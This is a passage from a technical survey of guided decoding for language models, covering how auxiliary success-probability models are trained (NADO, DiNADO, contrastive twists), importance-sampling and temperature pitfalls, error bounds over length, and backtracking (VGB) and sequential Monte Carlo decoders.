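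They also used CD-Q to choose between short blocks of text sampled from a version of PaLM 2-XXS fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Choosing from 8 candidates per block gave about the same win rate and total KL divergence (roughly 5 nats) as choosing from 32 with the original model. About half of that divergence came from DPO and the rest from CD-Q.

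These are real successes, but the tasks were favourable. The length reward is the logarithm of a reply's length divided by 1,024 tokens. Writing more always gives a higher reward than stopping, for any model, so an auxiliary model that makes the end token less likely will help almost any base model. Helpfulness is less clear-cut, but a reply that opens with an insult is likely to score badly whichever model in the same family finishes it.

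Guidance also depends only on the ratios between scores, so the old scores still give the right guidance if a new base model is twice as likely to succeed after every token. Choosing the best of several blocks requires only the right ranking. Measuring how much accuracy the transferred model lost would require comparing it with a second auxiliary model trained for the new base model, rather than with best-of-K.

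Hu and colleagues (2026) also found that their auxiliary models improved the base model's replies even though they were trained on responses by other writers. As with PaLM 2, the reward was for a general quality of the reply, and different writers are likely to fall short of it in similar ways.

Transfer should be harder when success depends on the model's abilities. Suppose a weak model solves a problem 20% of the time by algebra and 50% of the time by trying numbers. A stronger model succeeds 90% of the time by algebra and 60% of the time by trying numbers. If the stronger model is equally likely to start either way, it solves the problem 75% of the time without guidance. With scores learned from the weak model, it starts with algebra only 29% of the time, and its success rate falls to 69%. Scores learned from its own completions would have raised the rate to 78%, even if they guided only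 that first choice. An update that improves a model's algebra can therefore make previously helpful guidance harmful, even though the auxiliary model has not changed.

Whoever updates a base model can check for this before retraining anything by sampling complete texts from the new model, running the oracle on them, and comparing the acceptance rate with the auxiliary model's predictions. In the A/B example, the scores learned from human text imply an overall acceptance rate of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, but the oracle would accept only 0.30 of the base model's samples. They need to compare the rates separately for different openings, because an auxiliary model that predicts 0.30 after both A and B would match the overall rate and still give no guidance. In this example, the separate comparison would show that the scores rank A and B in the wrong order.

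## When base-model samples contain too few successes or too little variety

Samples from the base model get the right labels on average, but a training set may contain too few successes to learn from. If the base model succeeds once in a thousand attempts at each prompt, 32 samples per prompt will include a success for only about 1 − 0.999³² = 3.2% of prompts. For the rest, every label is 0, so the best-fitting predictions are near zero for every token. Guidance depends on the ratios between these predictions, and 32 failures give almost no information about those ratios.

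An auxiliary model can apply what it learns from one prompt to others. CommonGen has 32,651 keyword sets for training, so 32 samples for each make about a million sentences. At a success rate of 0.1%, about a thousand of these would succeed. But the rate may be much lower. Without the keywords in its input, the base model produced sentences containing only 8.5% of them. If keywords appeared independently, a given set of four would appear together in about one in 19,000 sentences, giving about 55 successes in the million.

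Samples can also be too similar. In the formality task, the eight translations of a Spanish text were usually identical, so seven of them added nothing.

### Sampling from a partly trained guide

To get more successes, Meng and colleagues draw texts from a guided model q̂ that uses a partly trained auxiliary model. They multiply each text's loss by p(y)/q̂(y), a standard technique called importance sampling. The expected loss stays the same, because q̂(y) · p(y)/q̂(y) = p(y).

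Suppose the guided model q̂ succeeds 10% of the time and the base model 0.1% of the time. Then 32 samples from q̂ include at least one success 97% of the time. Accepted texts get an average weight of 0.01 and rejected texts 1.11. These weights correct for the extra successes, so the auxiliary model still learns the base model's chance of success rather than the guided model's.

These weights can become very uneven because each text's weight is a product over its tokens. Suppose each token multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average weight stays at 1, but the median is 0.61 after 100 tokens and 0.08 after 500. A few texts with very large weights dominate the loss.

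Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that accurate estimates generally need about exp(D) samples, where D is the KL divergence of the sampling distribution from the target distribution. Here D is KL(p||q̂). At 0.05 nats per token, D is 5 nats over 100 tokens, which requires about 150 samples, and 10 nats over 200 tokens, which requires about 22,000.

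In NADO, a better-guided model can be a worse source of training data. The exactly guided model q* never writes a rejected text, so every label would be 1, and predicting 1 everywhere would give the lowest loss. No weighting can restore the missing failures, because q* gives them zero probability, which also makes KL(p||q*) infinite. The method therefore works only while the guided model q̂ still produces rejected texts reasonably often.

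Sampling from both the base model and q̂ avoids this. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that importance sampling also works with a mixture of distributions. If half the texts come from each, the weight is p divided by the average of p and q̂, so it cannot exceed 2. In the example, 16 samples from each would include a success 82% of the time.

Another option is to cap the weights, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as trading a small bias for bounded variance. In NADO, this bias would make the predicted success probabilities too high, because the largest weights belong to texts that the guided model avoids, and most of those are failures.

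NADO could also reduce the variance without adding bias by weighting each prefix's loss only by the p/q̂ ratio for the tokens after the prefix. All texts that share a prefix have the same ratio up to that point, so that part of the weight doesn't affect which R̂ is best for the prefix.

### Aiming at the accepted texts

Contrastive twist learning requires samples from q*, the distribution of accepted texts, so it weights each text y sampled with the partly trained guide by p(y) · C(y)/q̂(y). These weights become more even as the guide improves, and they are all equal when the guidance is exact.

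Zhao and colleagues tested this on a rare event by prompting a small story-writing model with "Once upon a time, there was a" and accepting only stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. The base model could need hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce one. After training on reweighted samples, the guided model produced nearly exact samples from the target distribution, with orders of magnitude fewer drafts than the base model needed with resampling.

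Training still needs a first success, because if no sampled text passes, every weight is zero and there is nothing to learn from. A graded oracle helps because it gives a text with a 1% chance of being toxic more weight than one with a 0.01% chance, even though both fail the test. Zhao and colleagues used such a graded target in a separate comparison of training methods, partly because it gives a smoother signal. In that comparison, the KL divergence of the guided model from the target, KL(q*||q), was 1.07 nats with contrastive learning and 2.00 with FUDGE's loss. But a graded target allows some texts that the strict rule would exclude.

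Pushing a model towards a rare event can also make it concentrate on a few easily discovered kinds of success, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns. In the keyword task, for example, a guide might learn one sentence pattern that fits the words and rarely try any other. If another pattern turns up, its very large weight makes the estimates jump.

### Why NADO needed a warm-up

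Importance sampling needs a guide that is already somewhat useful. NADO gets one from its warm-up on accepted texts. Meng and colleagues always used the warm-up when the base model hadn't seen the keywords, and said that training wouldn't work in practice without it.

They ran this test on CommonGen, on Yelp reviews with seven required words, and on news sentences with four. In the last two, the words had to appear in a given order and exact form. The table shows the share of required words that appeared in the output.

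| | Yelp | News | CommonGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model not given the keywords | 5.4% | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| With warm-up only | 75.4% | 66.7% | 79.7% |
| With warm-up and NADO | 95.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% |

The warm-up accounts for most of the rise, but NADO training then removes most of the remaining omissions. The results table has no row for NADO without the warm-up on this base model, so how badly NADO fails without it is unknown. The table also doesn't separate the effect of importance sampling from the effect of starting with better weights.

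The accepted texts for the warm-up probably came from the datasets, since the base model would have produced very few. For Yelp and News, Meng and colleagues made the training keyword lists by picking words from existing sentences, so each sentence was a success for its own list. Human sentences would be a poor source of final labels, but they do less harm in the warm-up. There they determine which texts the guide proposes, and the weights correct for that choice if there are enough samples.

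The warm-up lowered coverage when successes were already common. With a base model that saw the keywords, adding the warm-up to NADO reduced coverage from 96.7% to 92.8% on Yelp and from 91.9% to 86.1% on News. On Yelp, the warm-up alone had reached 94.2%, so the NADO training that followed it lowered coverage.

### Does the temperature correction work?

When the base model's samples are nearly identical, Meng and colleagues raise the sampling temperature T above 1. They describe this as sampling from p(y)^(1/T) and multiply the loss by p(y)^(1−1/T) to compensate. These two factors multiply to p(y), so the correction looks exact.

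It is exact if the temperature applies to whole texts. The probabilities p(y)^(1/T) don't add to one, but dividing them by their total only multiplies the loss for a prompt by a constant. Ordinary software applies temperature one token at a time, however, and rescales after each. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes out the result, which in this case is

r(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · …)

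The normalizer Z at each step is the sum of p(token | prefix)^(1/T) over the vocabulary, so it depends on the prefix. NADO's coefficient omits these normalizers. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) call it a common misconception that token-level and sequence-level temperature are equivalent.

For example, a base model might continue some prefix with X or Y with equal probability. X ends the text, and the oracle accepts it. Y leads to one of ten equally likely endings, all of which the oracle rejects. The true R is therefore 0.5. Every choice is between equally likely tokens, so temperature changes nothing and every text should have a weight of 1. But at T = 5/3, NADO's coefficient gives the text with X a weight of 0.76 and each text with Y a weight of 0.30 (counting probabilities from this prefix onwards), so the auxiliary model would learn R = 0.72. If Y led to five such ten-way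 choices in a row, it would learn 0.99.

In general, with T above 1, the error gives too little weight to texts that pass through many uncertain choices. Weighting each text by p(y)/r(y) corrects this, provided r(y) is computed from the probabilities the sampler actually used to draw its tokens. Sampling from the whole-text version instead would be much harder because its next-token probabilities depend on the continuations after each candidate, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. This dependence also makes R hard to compute.

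The NADO experiments don't establish how much this matters in practice. At T = 5/4, BLEU rose from 20.84 to 21.04 and formality fell from 0.54 to 0.53. At T = 5/3, BLEU was 20.77 and formality was 0.52. For most translations, the base model put nearly all its probability on one output, so the missing factors were probably close to 1, which they would not be for open-ended writing.

### What truncated sampling never shows

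In the keyword task, Meng and colleagues used top-p sampling, drawing each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens that together held at least 80% of the probability. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) calls the excluded tokens the "truncation blind spot". If these tokens hold 10% of the probability on average, about 88% of 20-token sentences sampled from the base model without this restriction would contain at least one.

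The auxiliary model therefore gets no labels for what follows these tokens, and its scores there depend on generalisation. Importance weights can't help because they can't reweight a text that can never be sampled. *Stale but Stable* (2026), which addresses the same problem in reinforcement learning, suggests either applying the same truncation in training or turning it off during sampling. For NADO, the first option would mean truncating during guided decoding too, which would make the system consistent but prevent it from writing any keyword outside the top 80%.

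NADO's penalty for breaking the consistency condition covers the whole vocabulary, so it also constrains the scores of tokens excluded by truncation. Suppose the kept tokens hold exactly 80% of the probability and the auxiliary model has learned the truncated model's success rates. The condition then holds only if the excluded tokens have, on average, the same R̂ as the prefix. In effect, the penalty treats the excluded tokens as neutral, which is a reasonable guess for most tokens but a bad one for a missing keyword.

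Truncation may also help explain why the warm-up was necessary. If a base model that isn't given the keywords never ranks "NeurIPS" in its top 80%, the truncated model can't produce a success, however many samples are drawn. The sentences accepted in the warm-up, by contrast, contain the word.

### DiNADO's variance argument

Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that rare successes make NADO's training signal too noisy. They take the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the prediction R̂, which is

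(R̂ − C) / (R̂(1 − R̂))

If the oracle accepts a text whose prefix had a prediction below δ, the square of this derivative is more than 1/δ². If a share μ of the samples contradict the prediction this strongly, and the average derivative is smaller than α, the variance is at least μ/δ² − α², which grows without limit as δ approaches zero.

The argument overstates the problem in two ways. First, it treats μ as fixed, but successes become rarer as R falls. When R̂ is correct, the variance is 1/(R(1 − R)), which is about 1,000 at R = 0.001, whereas 1/δ² would give a million. Second, training changes R̂ only through the network's weights. If the network produces R̂ through a sigmoid, the usual final step for a yes-or-no prediction, the derivative with respect to the sigmoid's input is R̂ − C. Its variance is R(1 − R) when R̂ is correct, which shrinks as success becomes rarer. This better matches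 the paper's abstract, which cites vanishing gradients as a problem.

The conclusion still holds, but for a simpler reason. Guidance requires an estimate of R within a small percentage of its true value, which takes far more samples when R is small. Estimating an R of 0.001 to within 10% takes about 100,000 samples, compared with 100 for an R of 0.5.

### Reweighting distinct texts

Lu and colleagues address this by training on a set of distinct texts. They either sample until they have enough different ones or use beam search, which looks for the most likely texts. They then weight each text in proportion to its probability under the base model, with the weights adding to one.

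Suppose a translation model writes one version 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each. Eight ordinary samples will all be the common version 43% of the time, and if one alternative appears, it makes up an eighth of the data. Eight distinct texts would instead include seven alternatives, each with a weight of about 1%, close to its true share.

Unlike importance sampling, this reweighting changes the expected loss, because it ignores every text outside the set. If the set holds a share m of the base model's probability, the reweighted distribution's KL divergence from the base model is −ln m, or 0.03 nats in the example. For long, varied texts, even the most likely few dozen may hold almost none of the probability. The weights also become uneven. A text whose log-probability is 10 nats higher than another's gets 22,000 times the weight. If none of the distinct texts passes, every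 label is still 0 after reweighting.

The sample-size study used CommonGen, with GPT-2 Large as the base model and GPT-2 Base as the auxiliary model. DiNADO-Soft is one of the versions that separate the scale of the predictions from their relative sizes. Each cell gives coverage and BLEU on the development set.

| Samples per keyword set | NADO | DiNADO-Soft | DiNADO-Soft with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
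| 2 | 85.1% / 24.0 | 86.1% / 24.3 | 88.6% / 25.3 |
| 4 | 87.4% / 25.1 | 92.7% / 26.6 | 96.7% / 28.6 |
| 8 | 91.3% / 27.4 | 94.5% / 28.8 | 96.6% / 30.6 |
| 16 | 93.8% / 29.1 | 96.1% / 29.4 | 97.5% / 30.9 |
| 32 | 97.6% / 30.8 | 97.1% / 30.9 | 97.9% / 31.3 |
| 64 | 97.8% / 30.8 | 97.0% / 30.9 | 98.6% / 31.6 |

Without guidance, GPT-2 Large fine-tuned on the task scored 87.4% on coverage and 27.6 on BLEU, so NADO trained on two samples did worse than no guidance on both measures. With four samples, the new design added 5.3 points of coverage and reweighting added another 4.0. The resulting coverage nearly matches NADO's with 32 samples, but BLEU is still 2.2 points lower, and closing that gap takes 16 samples with reweighting.

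Collecting four distinct texts may also take more than four draws, so the reduction in generation is less certain than the reduction in training examples. The study shows that reweighting helps when samples are few, but it doesn't test what happens when successes are rare, because the base model already included 87% of the keywords.

### Branching from promising prefixes

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw every token from the original model but periodically shift the sampling budget towards prefixes that seem more likely to reach the rare event. They choose these prefixes using the model's internal activations, without training a separate model to propose texts. On safety-related tasks, this method estimated rare-event probabilities more efficiently and reliably than direct sampling.

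Suppose one opening in a hundred has R = 0.1 and the rest have R = 0, for an overall success rate of 0.1%. Thirty-two continuations of the right opening include at least one success 97% of the time, compared with 3% for 32 complete texts sampled from the start. If an opening gets ten continuations instead of one, each must have a weight of one tenth to keep the overall estimate unbiased.

Liu and colleagues use the idea to estimate probabilities, but it is also well suited to training an auxiliary model. The base model writes every continuation, so the labels for prefixes after the branch need no correction, and only the shared prefixes before it need the fractional weights. It is hard to recognise a promising opening before any text has succeeded, and such an opening may not be detectable from activations for every oracle.

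*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) illustrates how much such information can help when training a model to reason. In its simplified setting of a tree with H levels of decisions, learning from the final reward alone takes a number of samples that grows roughly as 2^H/H. With an added reward for the part of a solution that can still lead to the right answer, the number grows only slightly faster than H. But this requires identifying that part, which a judge of finished texts can't do by itself.

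## How errors in the guidance grow with length

A trained auxiliary model gets the success probabilities slightly wrong, and guided decoding relies on it again at every token. Over several hundred tokens these small errors may cancel, or they may carry the text far from the target distribution q*. The outcome depends largely on whether the predictions meet the consistency condition, as the true success probabilities always do:

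R̂(prefix) = Σ p(t | prefix) · R̂(prefix + t)

A network's predictions usually don't meet this condition, because an ordinary network has no constraint relating its output for one prefix to its outputs for the next.

### NADO's two bounds

In 2022, Meng and colleagues proved two limits on the error of the guided model q. Both assume that every estimate is within a factor δ of the truth, so that R̂/R lies between 1/δ and δ at every prefix. For texts of L tokens,

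KL(q*||q) < (2L + 2) ln δ

If the estimates also meet the consistency condition, the limit no longer depends on length:

KL(q*||q) < 2 ln δ

With errors of up to 10% (δ = 1.1) and 100 tokens, the first limit is 19.3 nats and the second is 0.19.

The proof follows the probability of a whole text. The guided model uses R̂ in place of R in the exact rule, so at each step it must also divide by Z, the sum of the reweighted probabilities over the vocabulary, to make them add to one. Successive R̂s cancel along the text, as the Rs do in the exact rule, which leaves

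q(y) = p(y) · R̂(y) / (R̂(prompt) · Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_L)

For an accepted text, q*(y) = p(y)/R(prompt), so

q*(y)/q(y) = R̂(prompt)/R(prompt) · 1/R̂(y) · Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_L

The first two factors are at most δ each. Every Z is at most δ², because it compares two estimates that can be wrong in opposite directions. The logarithm of the product is therefore at most (2L + 2) ln δ. Consistency makes every Z equal to 1, and only the first two factors remain. (The printed proof has the ratio inside the KL divergence upside down, but the limits hold either way.)

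Both limits are far too high when the errors are small. At any prefix, the guided model's next-token distribution is the exact one multiplied by R̂/R and rescaled. The logarithm of R̂/R varies by at most 2 ln δ, so Hoeffding's lemma limits the divergence at that token to (ln δ)²/2. With 10% errors, this adds up to 0.45 nats over 100 tokens, about a fortieth of NADO's figure. The same argument applied to whole texts gives 0.0045 nats for consistent estimates, so consistency still lowers the limit by a factor of L.

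Both bounds assume that R̂ is exactly zero wherever R is zero, which happens when a prefix can no longer lead to an accepted text. Neural networks rarely output exact zeros. If the guided model has a 0.1% chance at each step of choosing a token that rules out acceptance, about a third of its 400-token texts will fail, and neither bound covers this case.

If the predictions meet the consistency condition everywhere and match the oracle on every finished text, working backwards from the end shows that they equal R at every prefix. The error that the second bound allows therefore comes entirely from misjudging finished texts.

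### A 10% error repeated 400 times

Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a small inconsistency does add up. The base model chooses each token from a, b and c with equal probability, and the oracle rejects any text that contains c. The tokens a and b are equally good, so q* chooses each with probability 1/2. The guide correctly scores c as zero but overrates every prefix ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. The guided model then chooses a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε).

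At ε = 0.1, that probability is 0.524. The expected number of a's in 400 tokens is then 209.5 instead of 200, a shift of about one standard deviation (10). The total variation distance from q* is 0.19 at 100 tokens, 0.37 at 400 and 0.98 at 10,000. At that length, the guided model and q* write almost entirely different sets of texts, although every estimate is still within 10% of the truth. All of these texts pass, so the acceptance rate would not reveal the error.

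This guide breaks the consistency condition by only about 5% at each step. The average of its predictions one token ahead is 1.05 times the true value of the current prefix. Its prediction for the current prefix itself is 1.1 times the true value if the prefix ends in a, and exactly the true value if it ends in b.

A consistent guide could not favour a in this way and stay within 10% of the truth. To produce the same token probabilities, it would have to raise all its later predictions with each additional a. By the end, its predictions would be 4.3 times too high for a text with 220 a's and about 11 times too low for a text with 180. The inconsistent guide avoids such large errors because it overrates only the latest a and does not carry the increase into later predictions.

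### Guidance that arrives one token late

In a second example, the guide gives the right values one step late. The base model generates L random zeros and ones, and the reward is the share of ones. With η = 1/L, each token is a 1 with probability 0.73 under q*. The delayed guide gives each prefix the correct value for that prefix without its last token. The value it gives is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.9.

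The guide gives every candidate for the next token the same score, because its score does not yet depend on which one is chosen. The guided model is therefore identical to the base model and writes ones half the time. Its KL divergence from q*, KL(q||q*), measures the loss in the penalised objective and is 0.12 nats per token, or 48 nats over 400 tokens.

Delays like this can easily arise in practice. For example, a line of algebra may be hard to judge until the next line simplifies it. Rohatgi and colleagues tested this idea with strings of bits divided into segments. The last bit of each segment shows whether the bits before it had the right parity (an odd or even sum). Networks learned the values at these last positions much sooner than the values one position earlier, where the choice had to be made.

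They also note that neither failure can occur when the estimates are the exact values for some other oracle. Each estimate is then the base model's true average of the scores that the estimates themselves give to finished texts, which is the consistency condition. This is the same principle as NADO's second bound, extended to graded rewards. In both cases, the guided model's only error is that its target may be slightly wrong.

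One way to guarantee consistency is to define the predictions through a second language model q̃:

R̂(prefix) = R̂(prompt) · q̃(prefix)/p(prefix)

The condition holds automatically because the next-token probabilities of q̃ add to one. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why such implicit values have seemed to guide single tokens better than values learned by regression. They add that implicit values may be harder to learn.

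### When exact consistency lowered quality

In 2024, Lu and colleagues tested this kind of guarantee. One version of their system, DiNADO-Hard, uses a network that predicts the overall success rate R̂(prompt) and relative scores for the possible next tokens. The consistency condition then determines every later R̂. Their formulas imply the definition above, with the guided model as q̃. The other version, DiNADO-Soft, predicts a separate scale at each step and keeps NADO's penalty for breaking the condition.

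The table shows BLEU and keyword coverage on the CommonGen development set, with GPT-2 Large as the base model. The auxiliary model was either a separate GPT-2 Base or a few extra layers of similar total size.

| | Separate GPT-2 Base | Extra layers |
|---|---|---|
| NADO | 30.8 / 97.6% | 30.3 / 97.1% |
| DiNADO-Hard | 28.9 / 97.7% | 28.3 / 97.5% |
| DiNADO-Soft | 31.6 / 98.6% | 29.9 / 97.8% |

Exact consistency lowered BLEU by about two points compared with NADO and left coverage almost unchanged. The gap between Hard and Soft may be slightly inflated, because Soft's score of 31.6 comes from a run with 64 reweighted samples per keyword set, and the results table gives no sample count for Hard. With 32 samples and no reweighting, Soft scored 30.9, still two points ahead of Hard.

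Lu and colleagues think that the guarantee makes the oracle's verdicts harder to learn. If the initial estimate R̂(prompt) is too high, later predictions can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. In the A/B model, the acceptance rate is 0.3, so exact guidance makes every accepted text 3.3 times as likely as under the base model. If the network starts from 0.45 instead of 0.3, the same guidance gives each accepted text a prediction of 1.5. To keep the predictions at 1 or below, the guidance could make accepted texts at most 2.2 times as likely, and a third of the output would still be rejected. A network with a separate scale at each step can correct a bad initial estimate as it processes more of the text.

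This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The result doesn't contradict the theory, because NADO's second bound compares consistent and inconsistent estimates of equal accuracy, and the guarantee of consistency may have made the estimates less accurate. CommonGen's sentences are also too short for consistency to help much. By the Hoeffding limits, a consistent guide with errors of up to 53% is as safe over 20 tokens as an inconsistent guide with errors of up to 10%. Over 2,000 tokens, the consistent guide could be wrong by a factor of about 70 and still be as safe as the inconsistent one. A test on long texts would therefore be more informative.

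As a compromise, NADO and DiNADO-Soft penalize the KL divergence between the current prediction and the average prediction one token later, treating each as the probability that a coin lands heads. Meng and colleagues trained NADO on CommonGen with and without the penalty. Both versions maintained keyword coverage, but text quality stayed steadier over many epochs with the penalty. In Lu and colleagues' training runs, NADO's penalty term first rose and then slowly fell below 0.5, while DiNADO's stayed below 0.5 throughout.

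The penalty is weakest where success is rare. If the current prediction is 0.30 and the average one step later is 0.36, the penalty is 0.0083. For predictions of 0.0030 and 0.0036, it is about 150 times smaller, even though the relative gap, which is what distorts the guidance, is the same.

### Small average errors are not enough

NADO's bounds require accuracy at every prefix, but training can only make errors small on average. Rohatgi and colleagues show that small average errors can guarantee very little. In one of their examples, the oracle accepts a single string of L random bits. The guide scores every prefix in the first half as zero and every prefix in the second half correctly. For a 40-bit string, the true R is at most about one in a million throughout the first half, so no prediction is wrong by more than that. Yet the guide doesn't help find the first 20 bits, and guessing them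 takes about a million attempts.

Averaging the relative error over the base model's texts doesn't solve the problem, because the base model may almost never write the openings needed for q*. In a second example, the guide has almost no error by this measure but contains no information about the right continuation, and no decoding method can recover that continuation.

The absolute error is more useful when it is small compared with R(prompt). If every prediction is off by at most 5% of R(prompt), adding that amount to all of them keeps the average ratios of R̂ to R and of R to R̂ under q* below 1.1. The addition also keeps good prefixes from getting scores near zero. Choosing the amount to add requires knowing R(prompt), which is how often the base model succeeds on the prompt.

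### Decoding with an eraser

The delayed guide shows that information can arrive too late for choosing a token but in time for deleting it. Rohatgi and colleagues use this in VGB, a decoding method that can go back. From each prefix, VGB gives these weights to its options:

- appending a token t: p(t | prefix) · R̂(prefix + t)
- deleting the last token: R̂(prefix)

The algorithm chooses one option at random, in proportion to the weights. For technical reasons, the analysed version also stays where it is half the time. Without the option to delete, the algorithm would be ordinary guided decoding.

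With the delayed guide, VGB deletes the last token 65% of the time if it is a 0 and 41% of the time if it is a 1. The guide cannot influence which of the two is added, but it affects how long each one stays in the sequence.

VGB generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 for drawing random solutions to a problem when only rough counts of the solutions are available. Multiplying all the weights at a prefix by the prefix's base probability doesn't change the probabilities of the walk's next steps. After this scaling, the step from a prefix to a longer one has the same weight as the step back, p(longer prefix) · R̂(longer prefix). In the long run, a random walk with symmetric weights visits each place in proportion to the total weight of the steps leaving it. A finished text has only one such step, the deletion of its last token, with weight p(y) · R̂(y). If the true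 oracle scores finished texts, this weight equals p(y) · C(y), which is proportional to q*(y).

In the long run, the finished texts that VGB visits follow q* exactly, even if the estimates for unfinished prefixes are wrong. Those errors affect only how long the walk takes, provided the guide never assigns zero to a prefix that could still succeed.

### The price of going back

The walk is slow even when the estimates are perfect. By the consistency condition, the weights for appending a token add up to R̂(prefix), which is also the weight for deleting one. After the first token, VGB is therefore equally likely to move forwards or backwards, so it needs about L² moves to first reach length L. A 400-token sequence takes about 160,000 moves, compared with 400 for ordinary guided decoding.

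The formal guarantee requires a similar amount of computation. If every estimate for an unfinished prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and the oracle scores finished texts, the number of steps needed to come close to q* grows roughly as L²(1 + ε)⁴. The walk may stop at an unfinished text, so the program has to repeat it up to about L times, and the total number of steps grows roughly as L³. A modified walk reduces this to L², which Rohatgi and colleagues think may be the limit for methods of this kind. When success is rare, drawing complete texts until one passes can require exponential computation, far more than either walk needs.

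A second, much weaker guarantee needs only the average accuracy under q* described above, not the true oracle. At 100 tokens and 10% average error, for 90% of texts sampled from q*, VGB's probability of producing the text is at least 1/58,000 of its probability under q*. This rules out an exponential loss but doesn't ensure that the output resembles q*. The proven bound on the number of steps also rises to about L⁵.

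### What the experiments found

Rohatgi and colleagues first repeated the example with a, b and c using trained networks and texts of 5 to 10 tokens. VGB's output was closer to q* than that of ordinary guided decoding, and its advantage grew with length. On the parity task, ordinary guided decoding has to guess once per segment until the networks learn the hard positions, so with ten segments it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. VGB found accepted strings faster, even in wall-clock time.

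They then trained a small language model to write balanced brackets and gave it an unusual opening that it completed correctly only 2.8% of the time. They used each method, without access to the true oracle, to generate 3,000 completions of 17 tokens.

| | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Ordinary guided decoding | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
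| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

The version with momentum changes direction less often. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight sampled tokens at each step was slightly more accurate, at 97.5%, but produced only 18 distinct correct strings.

VGB's accuracy is less impressive if a checker can test the finished string, because restarting ordinary guided decoding until a string passes would take about 29 steps on average, compared with VGB's 393. A better reason to use VGB is that its accepted texts should be closer to q*. To test this, Rohatgi and colleagues gave both methods the true oracle at the last position and compared where the opening brackets fell on 12 difficult prefixes. VGB had the smaller error on all 12, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39 for guided decoding with restarts.

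Drawing complete strings from the base model until one passed would have sampled from q* exactly, but would have taken about 604 steps on average, while VGB took 416. At acceptance rates of 1% to 10%, VGB saves about a third of the steps, but its samples follow q* only approximately. Its advantage should be much larger for longer texts with rarer successes.

The VGB program in these tests also differs from the one in the proofs because it stops at the first finished text it reaches. This saves time but can bias the result, as its designers acknowledge. Adding momentum cut the number of steps by a factor of five but lost most of the improvement in the distribution.

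The results with an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, were mixed. When the model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB came closer than ordinary guided decoding to the right distribution of list lengths, with an error of 70 against 92, a gap of about two standard errors. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the lists and on the number of distinct answers. In a separate comparison of accuracy, VGB's advantage disappeared when the auxiliary model saw only the base model's internal state at the latest token instead of the average state over the text so far.

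The last task was to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", which the base model did in 6 of 10,000 attempts. VGB used the same fixed estimate, α, for each remaining token's chance of following the rule, instead of a trained auxiliary model. If α is 0.3 and allowed tokens hold 90% of the base model's probability, VGB deletes a token 25% of the time. If they hold only 5%, it deletes one 86% of the time, so it tends to back out of phrases that call for a forbidden word. Masking can't delete tokens, and one of its sentences misspelled "hamburgers" as "hamburgars". GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's texts more coherent than those from masking across a broad range of α.

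### Resampling partial texts

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the same errors by developing many texts side by side. Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models with learned twists, such as those from contrastive twist learning, in place of R̂. With the guided model choosing the tokens, it works as follows:

1. Start K copies of the prompt with equal weights.
2. Multiply each copy's weight by Z, the factor that guided decoding uses for rescaling at that prefix, and add one token to the copy.
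3. When the weights become uneven, draw K copies from the current set in proportion to their weights, and make the weights equal again. Promising copies multiply and poor ones disappear.
4. At the end, multiply each weight by C(y)/R̂(y), and draw one text in proportion to the final weights.

Z is the average prediction one token later divided by the current prediction, so it measures how far the guide breaks the consistency condition. Ordinary guided decoding divides by Z and then discards it. In the proof of NADO's first bound, the product of these discarded factors makes the bound grow with length. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps the factors as weights. If the guide is consistent, every Z is 1 and no correction is needed until the end of the sequence.

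In the example with a, b and c, Z is 0.95 after an a and 1.05 after a b, so copies with fewer a's get larger weights. With the delayed guide, Z is 1.46 after a 1 and 0.54 after a 0. Resampling is therefore more likely to select copies that have just written a 1, and with enough copies the share of ones approaches the correct 73%.

With K copies, the method takes K steps per token, so 32 copies of a 400-token text need 12,800 steps. That is far fewer than VGB's 160,000, and the steps are easier to run in parallel. The method should also suit the parity task. About half the copies guess wrong in each segment, and the method removes them one token later, when the revealing bit appears. The chance that all 32 guess wrong in a given segment is about one in four billion.

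Resampling can't restore an opening once every copy of it has gone, and repeated resampling leaves many copies with the same early tokens. If those tokens contain a mistake that shows only hundreds of tokens later, all the copies may share it, whereas VGB can still delete tokens back to the mistake. The weights become exact as the number of copies grows without limit, but Rohatgi and colleagues point out that resampling methods lack guarantees for a limited amount of computation. Whether they can match VGB's guarantees is an open question.

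Beam search also develops several partial texts at once, but it always keeps the highest-scoring ones, which can fail even when the values are exact. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the base model writes 40 random bits. Strings that start with 1 have a reward of about two in a million. Strings that start with 0 have a reward of 1 if their last 20 bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. Halfway through, a prefix that starts with 1 has twice the mean value of one that starts with 0, so beam search discards every string that could have had a reward of 1 unless it keeps more than half a million prefixes. Drawing strings in proportion to base probability times reward would give an average reward of at least 1/3, because prefixes with lower values still have a chance of surviving.

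## Token scores from preference data and their use in training

Preference data record only which of two finished texts someone liked better. Most methods learn token scores from such data by adding up the scores of all the tokens in each text and training until the preferred text has the higher total. But many different sets of token scores give the same totals, and few of them guide a model correctly.

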